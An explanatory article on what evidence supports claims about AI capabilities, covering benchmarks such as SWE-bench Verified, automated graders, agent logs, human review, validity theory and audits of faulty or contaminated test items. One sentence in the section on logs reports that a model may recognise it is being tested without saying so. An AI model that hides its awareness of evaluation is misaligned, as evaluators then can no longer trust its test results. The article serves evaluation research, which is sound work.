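# Evidence for claims about what AI systems can do: benchmarks, automated graders, logs and human assessment

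## What a claim about an AI capability says and what can support it

AI evaluation tests what artificial intelligence systems can do and how well. Its results reach the public as claims, such as that a system writes working software, outperforms a rival, or cannot yet break into a computer network unaided. Companies use these claims to choose products, and governments and developers use them to judge how much risk a system carries. Evidence for these claims comes from standard tests, the programs and models that grade those tests, records of what a system did while it worked, and people who judge the results.

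An agent that repairs software bugs is built around a model, in this case a large language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model cannot open a file or run a program by itself. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it instructions and tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. This loop repeats until the job is finished or the computing budget runs out. The model and the scaffold together form the system, and a system that works through a task in such a loop with little human direction is an agent.

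Suppose its developers run this agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and this one has 500 tasks, or items, from twelve open-source Python projects. Each item gives the agent a project's code as it stood before the maintainers fixed a real bug, along with the original description of the problem (Brand and Denain, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, 2025). The agent responds with a patch, a change to the code. A grader is whatever decides whether an output is right. Here it is a program that runs two sets of tests the agent has not seen: tests that fail on the faulty code and should pass after a repair, and tests that passed before and should still pass. The patch must pass them all. The log, or transcript, records the agent's inputs, reasoning, commands, tool results and final patch.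 In this run, the agent solves 350 of the 500 tasks.

### Measurement, evaluation and claim

The resulting figure of 70% is a measurement, obtained by applying the scoring rule to the agent's patches. "The agent is good at repairs like these" is an evaluation, an interpretation of the number that requires a standard for "good" and some reason to think that the 500 tasks represent such repairs. "The agent can do software engineering" is a claim about work that the test did not include. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a vendor's presentation and reorganises a team around the product. The number may be accurate, but the director has gone from the measurement to the claim without the evaluation in between.

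Even as a measurement, a score describes a model only under particular test conditions, including its scaffold and token limit. The research organisation Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the rest of the set-up: a command line and file-editing tools, a limit of 2 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) of new text per task, no network access, and a copy of each project without its later history, so that the agent cannot look up the human repair. When Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, the scores of the models it re-tested rose significantly. Brand and Denain describe an older case in which a custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7's score from 62.3% to 70.2%, a difference of about 40 tasks in 500.

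Performance is what a system did in a particular test, here 350 repairs. Capability is what it would succeed at under stated conditions, including on untested occasions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", which makes capability a disposition, like fragility. Performance can fall short of capability for incidental reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of understanding other people's mistaken beliefs because she does not follow the wording of the question. Similarly, a model may assign higher probability to the right answer but be unable to give it in the required format. Performance can also overstate capability, most obviously when the system has seen the answers before.

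The claims a score can support depend on its reliability and validity. Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg, then 73, then 68 for the same person within a minute is unreliable. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a score. A scale that always shows 2 kg too much is perfectly reliable, but it gives the wrong weight. It would still show correctly whether the person had lost weight since last month, because the error cancels out. Most theories of validity therefore treat it as a property of an interpretation, not of the instrument. In the bug-repair test, running the agent again would reveal whether luck had affected the result, but not whether a faulty test program was rejecting the same correct patch every time.

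### Five kinds of claim

| Kind of claim | In the bug-repair example |
|---|---|
| It has done X once | The agent repaired this particular bug |
| It does X at a stated rate under stated conditions | It repairs 70% of such bugs in one attempt each, with this scaffold and budget |
| It is better than another system | It repairs more of these bugs than a rival agent |
| It can do things of a general kind | It can do software engineering |
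| It cannot do X | It cannot repair the bugs in the other 150 tasks |

One genuine success is enough to show that a system has done something once. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, concerning Paul Erdős's problem of how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. A correct proof establishes that claim without another run of the model. It is harder to tell whether a success is genuine when the answer is already public. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, given a short snippet of one task description, reproduced the human-written repair, including the exact condition that the repair had added to the code. A patch recalled from memory fixes the bug but is poor evidence that the model can work out a repair.

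One success shows almost nothing about how often a system succeeds. OpenAI itself reported the probability that its model would solve the Erdős problem at different amounts of computing, as METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, notes in a review of ways to express ability. A claim about a rate needs many trials on tasks that represent the stated kind, and it must state the conditions, including the number of attempts. A score of 350 out of 500 could come from an agent that always solves the same 350 tasks and never the rest, or from one with a 70% chance on every task. If attempts are independent and the user can recognise a working patch, three tries per task would raise the second agent's score to about 97% (1 − 0.3³) and leave the first's at 70%. Telling the two apart requires repeated runs of the same tasks.

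To support a claim that one system is better than another, both must be tested on the same items with the same grader, and the gap must be larger than luck would produce. A lead of one percentage point, for example, could easily vanish in a second run. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined ten public leaderboards. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the lead lacked at least one property that readers tend to assume: a meaningful size, consistency across tasks, or survival when one dataset is left out. The result can also depend on how much computing the models are allowed to use. The UK's AI Security Institute scored models at a range of computing limits, and its *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models gained more from a higher limit than older ones did. A low limit can therefore hide most of the difference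 between two systems. The newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so a claim that one system is better needs to specify the tasks and the computing limit.

A claim about a general ability needs evidence from tasks that cover that ability, and SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow part of software engineering. Brand and Denain report that human reviewers expected 39% of the repairs to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Nearly half of the items come from a single project, the web framework Django. They conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small to medium issues in Python projects on its own. It would not show whether the model can design a system or make sense of a vague request.

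Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, separates the steps between a result and a consequential claim. Evaluators generalise the result to further cases, read it as evidence of capability, extend it to new tasks, apply it to another system or workplace, and add assumptions about human review and consequences. Each step needs its own evidence, and evidence for two steps may not combine into one argument. In Reynolds's example from legal research, this can happen with a benchmark result and a study of a deployed tool even when both are sound. The practical remedy is often to narrow the claim. For example, the agent's 70% result reasonably supports the claim that it "repairs many small, well-described bugs in popular Python projects".

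"It cannot do X" is the hardest claim to support, because one genuine success would refute it no matter how many failures had been recorded. Failures count as evidence only if evaluators made a serious effort to get the best out of the system, which they call elicitation. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques such as better prompts, access to tools, a scaffold, and generating several answers and choosing the best. It cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. Results also depend on the computing budget during the test. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. If a score is still rising when the test stops, it is a lower bound on what the system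 can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) already treated demonstrated capabilities as the minimum that security measures must guard against.

Sometimes a model fails because the test is faulty. OpenAI examined 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and engineers found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. A convincing claim that a model can't do something therefore needs tasks known to be solvable, several well-made scaffolds, a budget raised until the score levels off, and logs showing that refusals and broken tools didn't cause the failures. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, for example, every model AISI tested stopped improving within AISI's usual budget. Even when scores level off, it is safest to name the methods that failed.

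A claim that a system lacks a capability can mean that the capability is completely absent or only that it is not robust. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguished capabilities that are completely absent, partially present and robustly present. If the agent repairs a bug and then fails on a reworded description of the same bug, the failure is evidence against robust presence but not against partial presence.

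### Four kinds of evidence

Benchmarks allow many systems to be tested over many trials under the same conditions at modest cost, so their scores are well suited to claims about rates and comparisons. The scores cover only the tasks in the set, and they become less informative over time, partly because of contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Ganhotra reports that scores on the public part of that benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after an audit found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

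Every score is based on grades for individual answers, and those grades have weaknesses of their own. A grading program applies the same rule to every answer, but it checks only what its programmers wrote into it. In one item that OpenAI describes, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name the task description never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem under another name fails. Reports and other open-ended answers have no such tests, so evaluators often use a language model as the judge. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, asks evaluators to check such judges against human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that automation draws evaluators towards abilities that machines can score easily. A grade cannot establish whether the grader's standard is the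 one that matters to the user.

Logs show how a result came about. In one Django task, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not explicitly call for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its recorded reasoning includes the remark that the parameter was perhaps added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, knowledge that OpenAI traced to the project's release notes. The score for that item shows only a pass. Logs can also help explain failures. AISI found refusals and faulty tool use among the 6,390 transcripts it analysed from its safety tests. But a log covers only one run and is an incomplete record of what happened inside the model. NAAIMES points out that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

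Human assessment can apply standards that nobody has managed to write into a program. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches that had passed the automatic tests. They judged many of the patches not good enough to accept into the project. Controlled trials measure whether people achieve more with a system than without it. Human judgement is slow and expensive, which keeps samples small. The maintainers' projects accounted for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Reviewers also miss defects. Three software developers reviewed each item in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but Brand and Denain later inspected a sample of the hardest items and estimated that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid. In 2026, OpenAI's engineers examined little more than a quarter of the benchmark and found defective items amounting to at least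 16% of the whole.

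## How a test score is connected to a capability

Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 problems from a mathematics olympiad, and its developer announces that it can reason. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so the claim depends on some connection between reasoning and the score. Psychologists have worked on the same problem for a century, with tests of intelligence, anxiety and school achievement. They call an abstract property of this sort a construct, and they use the term construct validity when asking whether a test measures it. Three competing accounts of construct validity disagree about what the connection between score and property consists of.

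### The network account

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote about tests that psychologists could not check against any accepted standard. An examiner can compare a new spelling test with dictation, but there was no such standard for anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl held that to make clear what something is, one states the laws in which it occurs. These laws, which may be statistical, link constructs such as anxiety to each other or to things people can observe. Together they form what Cronbach and Meehl called a nomological network. A construct has a place in science only if at least some of the laws in its network involve observations. A test measures a construct to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

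In one example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure either academic ambition or proneness to anxiety. Further studies find that the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45), with muddled thinking under electric shock (0.55) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68). The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, although they should if the test measured ambition. No single result settles the question, but together the results fit anxiety and count against ambition.

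A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Even after many successful predictions, the construct is "adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". Researchers must also share roughly the same network to agree on what a test measures. If one of them counts repressed hostility as aggressiveness and another counts only open assault, the same evidence can persuade the first that a test measures aggressiveness and the second that it does not. Two laboratories that understand "reasoning" differently can disagree in the same way about whether a test measures it.

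### The argument account

Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service in the United States, defined validity in 1989 as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores (quoted in Shepard, 1993, *Evaluating Test Validity*). In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), he wrote that validity is "a matter of degree, not all or none".

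The word "actions" makes this a demanding standard. Shepard gives the example of a test that schools use to decide which children should wait a year before starting kindergarten. The school must show that low scorers do better if they wait than if they don't, not just that low scorers later do worse at school. The comparative studies that Shepard cites found that waiting had no academic benefit and caused some emotional harm.

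Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, argued that the evidence a researcher should collect depends on the details of the proposed interpretation. The researcher first writes out the claims that lead from the score to its use, and then evaluates each of them. In the developed form of the approach, four claims typically connect the performance to a score, the score to similar items, those items to performance outside the test, and that performance to a decision. Reynolds's steps from a benchmark result to a consequential claim have much the same structure. The American professional standards for testing also define validity in terms of interpretations "for proposed uses of tests". Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, welcomed this wording because it makes interpretation and use a single idea.

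### The causal account

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, thought the field had overcomplicated validity. They argued that a test is valid for a property if the property exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Nobody can measure a property that does not exist, and if differences in an existing property don't affect the scores, the test is measuring something else or nothing.

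On this account, validity is a property of the test itself, and correlation cannot establish it. Even if the loudness of thunder correlated perfectly with the brightness of lightning, a microphone would not measure light. The causal claim is that differences in intelligence between people produce differences in their scores. It does not require that one person's intelligence produced that person's score.

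*Valid for What?* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) concludes that even a causal account of validity has to mention the purpose of the measurement, because both extreme standards for how strongly a property must influence scores fail. If scores must reflect every variation in the property and nothing else, no intelligence test qualifies, since a test has a finite number of questions and motivation also affects the result. Accepting any influence at all would let far too much qualify. For example, better reasoning may make a model more useful, and usefulness may bring it more users, but download counts would be a poor test of reasoning.

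### Three verdicts on the olympiad score

On the network account, the 15 correct answers confirm one prediction. The network also links "reasoning" to other tasks, such as drawing logical conclusions and planning, and to other abilities, such as working memory. The developer would need to show that models with high olympiad scores tend to do well where the network predicts they will, and that the scores do not simply reflect some unrelated ability.

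On the argument account, people need to know what the claim is for before they can judge it. A mathematics club that wants worked solutions to competition problems needs a correct answer key and evidence that the model does about as well on new problems. A law firm that wants help with contracts needs evidence that success in mathematics carries over to legal reasoning, and the olympiad score provides almost no evidence of that.

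On the causal account, the olympiad is a valid test of reasoning if reasoning is a real property in which models differ and those differences affect their scores. The plans of the club and the firm do not affect its validity. If the models differ only in how many of the answers they saw in training, the olympiad is not a valid test of reasoning, however well its scores correlate with those of other contaminated tests. Even a valid test would not prove the developer's claim, because this model's score might come from memorized answers.

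The accounts differ most clearly if researchers find that scores follow every prediction in the network, but that models reach their answers through a patchwork of unrelated procedures. On the network account, researchers can still use the word "reasoning". On the argument account, they can use the scores for any purpose for which the predictions have held up. On the causal account, the olympiad never measured reasoning, because there was no such property to measure. The choice of account therefore affects whether researchers should next test more abilities, study the intended use, or investigate how the answers come about. Borsboom and colleagues recommend the last, and want validation to examine the processes through which a property affects the scores.

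### Can a network do without real constructs?

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that the network account suits language models best. He objects to the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Research on the internal workings of models has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. He still thinks it would be too restrictive to stop speaking of model capabilities altogether, since such language helps people describe and predict what models do. He finds the argument account of little help in working out what "reasoning" means, and he points out that Kane himself thought theoretical constructs typically need a network.

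In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers start with the network, before writing any benchmarks. For reasoning, he borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers then build and check a benchmark for each task, such as continuing a number sequence or completing a syllogism, and use a weighted average of the task scores as the reasoning score. Across many models, this score should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If it doesn't, Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks before the network. He accepts that a theory of human minds may need revision for models, but he starts there because people who hear that a model "reasons" understand the word in its human sense.

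He says this approach avoids any commitment to real constructs inside models. That is true of the weighted average, which exists as soon as somebody calculates it, much as an index of social status exists once somebody combines income, education and neighbourhood. But on the causal account, such an index only summarises its components and measures nothing beyond them. A reasoning score of this kind could not explain why a model solves a problem. It could support predictions about new tasks, but only based on past correlations, which might not hold for a model trained differently.

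A researcher can explain the correlations between test scores by supposing that a common factor produces them. Freiesleben makes this step optional and treats the general factor as a constraint on the data, without assuming that it is real. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that models with such hidden variables can be interpreted consistently only if the variables are real. If they are right, Freiesleben can avoid assuming that the factor is real only by giving up the explanation. Cronbach and Meehl's original network account was less cautious than his. They defined a construct as a "postulated attribute" and defended the search for psychological processes that are revealed in performance but distinct from it.

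Freiesleben's fallback argument is that if real causes exist, they should produce systematic correlations, so a network that fits the data is at least a necessary sign of them. Even if no such causes exist, the argument goes, the fit partly justifies using human terms. This is a reasonable defence of the vocabulary, but it gives weaker support to claims about capability, which concern what a model would do in untested conditions. Whether models have stable properties that could support such claims is a question for measurement science as a whole.

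Freiesleben's method also treats a correlation across many models as if it should hold for each one. He considers a very high reasoning score and a very low working-memory score in the same model a conflict between theory and data. But a correlation allows exceptions, just as some tall people weigh little. One odd profile is a reason to look more closely at that model, but only a pattern of them would count against the network.

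The practical obstacle is building the network. Freiesleben is optimistic because running another benchmark on the same models is far easier than bringing the same people back for another test. But more scores do not supply a theory of how they should relate. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with networks, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

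### From a concept to a number

Much of the confusion about AI benchmarks arises earlier, when their designers have not decided what they want to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, adapt a framework from political science that separates four levels:

- The background concept is everything that people mean by a term. For mathematical reasoning, this might include solving problems, proving theorems and explaining a method.
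- The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to things one can observe. A designer might choose the solution of unfamiliar problems by sound steps, and specify what to record: whether the answer is right, how many steps are correct and how many are redundant.
- The measurement instrument is whatever produces the numbers, here the problems, the answer key, the instructions for graders and the rule for combining their marks.
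- The measurements are the resulting values, such as 75% correct.

Designers move down the levels by defining the concept, building the instrument and applying it. They then examine the results and, depending on what they find, may return to an earlier level. Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often appear to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. MATH's designers had "problem-solving abilities" in mind, while FrontierMath's were interested in what AI might contribute to mathematical research. A model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other even if neither was faulty.

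The separation also shows whether a dispute is conceptual or operational. Teachers can help answer the conceptual question of whether mathematical reasoning includes explaining a method without reading any code, but whether the grading program recognises a correct step is an operational question. One of Wallach and colleagues' own projects measured text that demeans social groups. A critic pointed out that its list of linguistic patterns omitted calling disabled people "inspirational", a gap that improving the accuracy of the counting would not have revealed.

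Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, approach the problem from the other end and begin with the claim. They ask whether it concerns a construct, such as reasoning, or a criterion, which one can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a linear algebra textbook. The answer determines which evidence matters most:

- If evaluators have measured the very thing they make the claim about, they mainly need to show that the items cover it and that the result holds in the relevant settings.
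- If they have measured one criterion and make a claim about another, they need to show that the first predicts the second.
- If the claim is about a construct, or depends on one as an intermediate step, they need evidence of construct validity, and with it some account of how the construct relates to others.

The wider the gap between what evaluators measured and what they claim, the more evidence they need. Olympiad scores might reasonably support a claim about textbook linear algebra, even without agreement on what mathematical reasoning is, but they give much weaker support to a claim of human-expert reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues apply the same approach to GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A GPQA score can support a claim about accuracy on questions of that kind, but is far from enough to support a claim about general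 reasoning. They agree with Freiesleben that claims about constructs require a nomological network, an account of how a construct relates to other constructs and to observable measures, and they say that AI still lacks an explicit one.

### Kinds of validity evidence

The accounts and frameworks share a set of terms for the evidence itself.

| Kind of validity | What it asks | AI example |
|---|---|---|
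| Content | Do the items cover what the claim is about, and nothing irrelevant? | A reasoning benchmark made up of olympiad problems leaves out common sense |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with a trusted outside measure, either now (concurrent) or later (predictive)? | Models with higher reasoning scores make fewer mistakes on real tax forms |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other measures of the same or a closely related construct? | Models that solve more olympiad problems also get higher marks from experts who assess their reasoning |
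| Discriminant | Do scores stay apart from measures of different things? | Mathematics scores do not depend on how often particular numbers appeared in the training data |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | A model that solves olympiad problems also solves textbook problems in other formats |
| Consequential | What are the effects, intended or not, of interpreting and using the scores in this way? | Developers who compete on olympiad scores may neglect other kinds of reasoning |

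Some of these checks have already exposed problems. Research from 2022, which Wallach and colleagues cite, found the dependence on number frequencies that the discriminant example rules out. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks describes such weaknesses more broadly.

Agreement between tests is convincing only when their methods are independent. Two benchmarks with the same question format, grader and leaked source material may agree because they share the same faults. If two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning disagree about how models rank, the cause may be a faulty grader or different definitions of reasoning. Statistical methods can help tell these causes apart, but only after someone has written the definitions down.

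Consequential validity is the most disputed of the six. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether a particular use of it is justified. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, likewise restrict validity to measurement and follow Borsboom in treating it as causal. The distinction is useful in applying the European Union's AI Act, which lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Even if a benchmark measures a capability accurately, regulators could set the threshold in the wrong place, and a better benchmark would not correct that mistake. Regulators therefore need evidence that the benchmark measures the capability and that the threshold is justified, whether or not the second is called validity.

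### When there is enough evidence

Validity theory has no obvious point at which to stop collecting evidence. Shepard observed in 1993 that every treatise on construct validation describes it as a never-ending process, and that this gives practitioners permission to stop with incomplete data. A developer can then stop after two convenient correlations, and a critic can reject any body of evidence as incomplete. Wallach and colleagues concede that there is no definitive answer to what counts as "sufficiently valid". They ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are high, and for a clear description of what the evaluators checked.

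A defender of the network account can reply that validity can be estimated, and that an estimate can be good enough. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a supposed test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which is by definition unrelated to creativity. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in common, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores is irrelevant. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity suggests that at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share is then between 36% and 84%, and further studies can narrow the range. Successful predictions in very different areas add more confidence than repeated success in one. Cronbach and Meehl would not allow a final decision to be based on the test until its predictions had held up. But the network does not determine how narrow the range must be for the estimate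 to be good enough.

The argument account is more practical. Shepard proposes starting from what a testing practice claims to achieve, and separating the questions its defenders must answer from academic refinements. Evaluators can then stop gathering evidence when every step in the argument has enough support for the decision at hand, so the mathematics club can stop long before the law firm. But whoever writes the argument also chooses the steps, and a developer can keep it short by leaving out the most doubtful assumption. The rule works only if outsiders can see the argument and add what is missing.

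Defenders of the causal account can say that the objection confuses validity with validation, a difference Larroulet Philippi compares to that between a true belief and a justified one. There is a fact about whether a test measures reasoning, even if the search for it is as open-ended as any other scientific inquiry. Under the causal account, the goal of that search is to trace how the property produces the scores, which is still a distant goal for complex abilities in language models. Something other than the property nearly always affects the scores too, so researchers must decide how much interference they can accept. Someone choosing a model for olympiad practice can tolerate a fair amount of memorised material in the score, but someone who wants to know whether the model can solve a new kind of problem can tolerate very little.

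## How benchmarks are built and scored, and where they fail

Benchmark designers decide what to measure, which items to include, what counts as a right answer and how to turn the answers into a score. A poor decision at any step weakens claims based on the score. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined how designers made these decisions in 445 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each presenting a language-model benchmark. The benchmarks therefore predate current models, and the selection may miss influential ones that companies released without peer review. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so the review's percentages are approximate.

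### Choosing the items and writing the answers

Designers begin with a phenomenon to measure, which may be an abstract construct such as reasoning or a practical skill such as writing database queries. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined their phenomenon, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something contested, such as "harmlessness". Bean and colleagues recommend defining the phenomenon precisely, saying what the definition leaves out, and measuring its parts separately. Their example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems from 2021. Its designers clearly stated that they wanted to test informal reasoning with problems that need only basic arithmetic. But they attributed the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logic, and a single score cannot show which of the two a weak model lacks.

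A benchmark should also measure only the phenomenon it is meant to measure. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) require answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model that reasons well can lose marks for a misplaced bracket. Evaluators can test the formatting skill separately or allow retries. GSM8K also tests calculation, which it isn't meant to measure. Its designers gave their own model a calculator, but other evaluators may not, and then the scores can't be compared. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as "12 × 7 + 5", that the scoring program works out.

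A benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% took all their items from datasets that were conveniently available. Convenient items can differ from the rest in ways that matter. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good AIME score would not predict how well a model performs on larger ones. The recommendation is to build a representative dataset, by random sampling or by dividing the field into parts and drawing from each, and to include reworded versions of the same question. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

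Designers often save effort by reusing items, and 42.6% of the benchmarks took at least some of theirs from earlier ones. Reused items keep any faults they had, and models are more likely to have already seen the answers. Bean and colleagues prefer new items, and they recommend that designers who reuse old ones acknowledge the limitations, explain their changes, and report how results differ between the original and new versions.

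Benchmark answer keys contain mistakes. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports an audit of 1,682 multiple-choice questions about software engineering from a benchmark called APTBench. In 43.2% of them, the answer marked as correct was wrong or was not the only correct option. In one question, options A and C are the same sentence, but only A gets credit. The audit relied largely on automated review, so the figure is an estimate. Errors on this scale limit how well an expert could score without seeing the key, and a model that scores well above that limit has probably learned the key.

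Finally, designers choose a metric. 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least in part on exact match, which compares an answer with the key, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues recommend reporting uncertainty and analysing errors to see whether models fail because they lack the ability being tested or for some other reason. They also ask designers to justify their benchmark's construct validity, and found that 53.4% of the papers offered at least some evidence for it. They judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of school mathematics, but are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

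### What a pass certifies

Exact-match scoring checks only whether the final answer matches the key. A lucky guess, or a solution with two mistakes that cancel out, therefore gets the same score as a sound solution. Random guessing on four-option questions scores 25% on average. Exact-match scoring can also reject a correct answer because of its form, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2", unless the scoring program allows for the variation.

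Unit tests run code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones, so a pass covers only those inputs. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark for code generation, describes an audit of its first 138 draft tasks by a colleague who had not written them. In 59 tasks, the tests were too weak to tell right programs from wrong ones. In 28, they required behaviour that the description did not mention, and in 7, the designers' own solution failed the tests or contradicted them. Altogether, 87 drafts had at least one defect. The audit caught these defects before release, but many benchmarks are released without one.

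Weak tests can change the results of a comparison. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that generated plausible but wrong repairs for SWE-bench Verified and added tests to reject them. The researchers then re-graded the 30 highest-ranked submissions. About 20% of the patches that had passed the original tests failed the stronger ones, and all 30 submissions changed rank. Some of the new tests may be too strict, but the old ranking clearly depended on what the original tests checked. No set of tests covers everything that matters in code, and the project maintainers METR consulted rejected many patches that had passed tests.

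A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that checks whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. A proof that passes establishes the theorem for every case it covers, whereas unit tests check only the cases that somebody chose. A small core program does the checking, so people who trust it do not need to trust the system that wrote the proof.

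A proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A careless translation of a problem about differences could therefore be false, or much easier to prove than the original. Someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and its definitions, though not the whole proof. Passing the check also doesn't show that the proof is original. Proof checkers are useful only where people can state the goal formally, which rules out most professional work, such as writing a persuasive letter.

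### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was itself an attempt to fix a faulty benchmark. In the original SWE-bench of 2023, some tests rejected correct repairs, some task descriptions were too vague, and some tests failed because of the operating system or Python version. OpenAI's reviewers checked 1,699 of the original tasks to select the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark.

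Its engineers audited the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, a selection that favours faulty tasks over a random sample. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they raised. They found serious defects in 59.4% of the audited tasks: 35.5% had tests that required a particular way of writing the repair, 18.8% had tests that checked for functions missing from the description, and 5.1% had other faults. One task comes from SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, whose maintainers had fixed three problems in a single change. The description covers only one of these problems, but the tests cover all three, so models often made the repair described and still failed.

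If nobody could solve the defective tasks without inside knowledge, the highest honest score on the whole benchmark would be about 84%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. OpenAI's sample excluded tasks that o3 passed reliably, so its engineers could not find faults in those tasks, such as tests that would accept a wrong repair. The audit is therefore good evidence of unfair failures but provides little evidence about undeserved passes, which the SWE-ABS researchers looked for.

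OpenAI also tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on each task for up to 15 turns, changing its approach along the way. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the human repair or exact details of the description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training, and stopped reporting them. Its examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised each model's score.

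OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* soon estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended successor, were broken. According to *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, that estimate summarises an automated review that judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken and a human review that judged 34.1% broken. It covers the whole public benchmark, unlike the 59.4%, which covers only tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

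In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, or 66%. In one, agents had followed the instructions and reported a name as "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". The 66% includes every task that needed a change, so it is not an estimate of how many were impossible to solve.

### High scores without solved tasks

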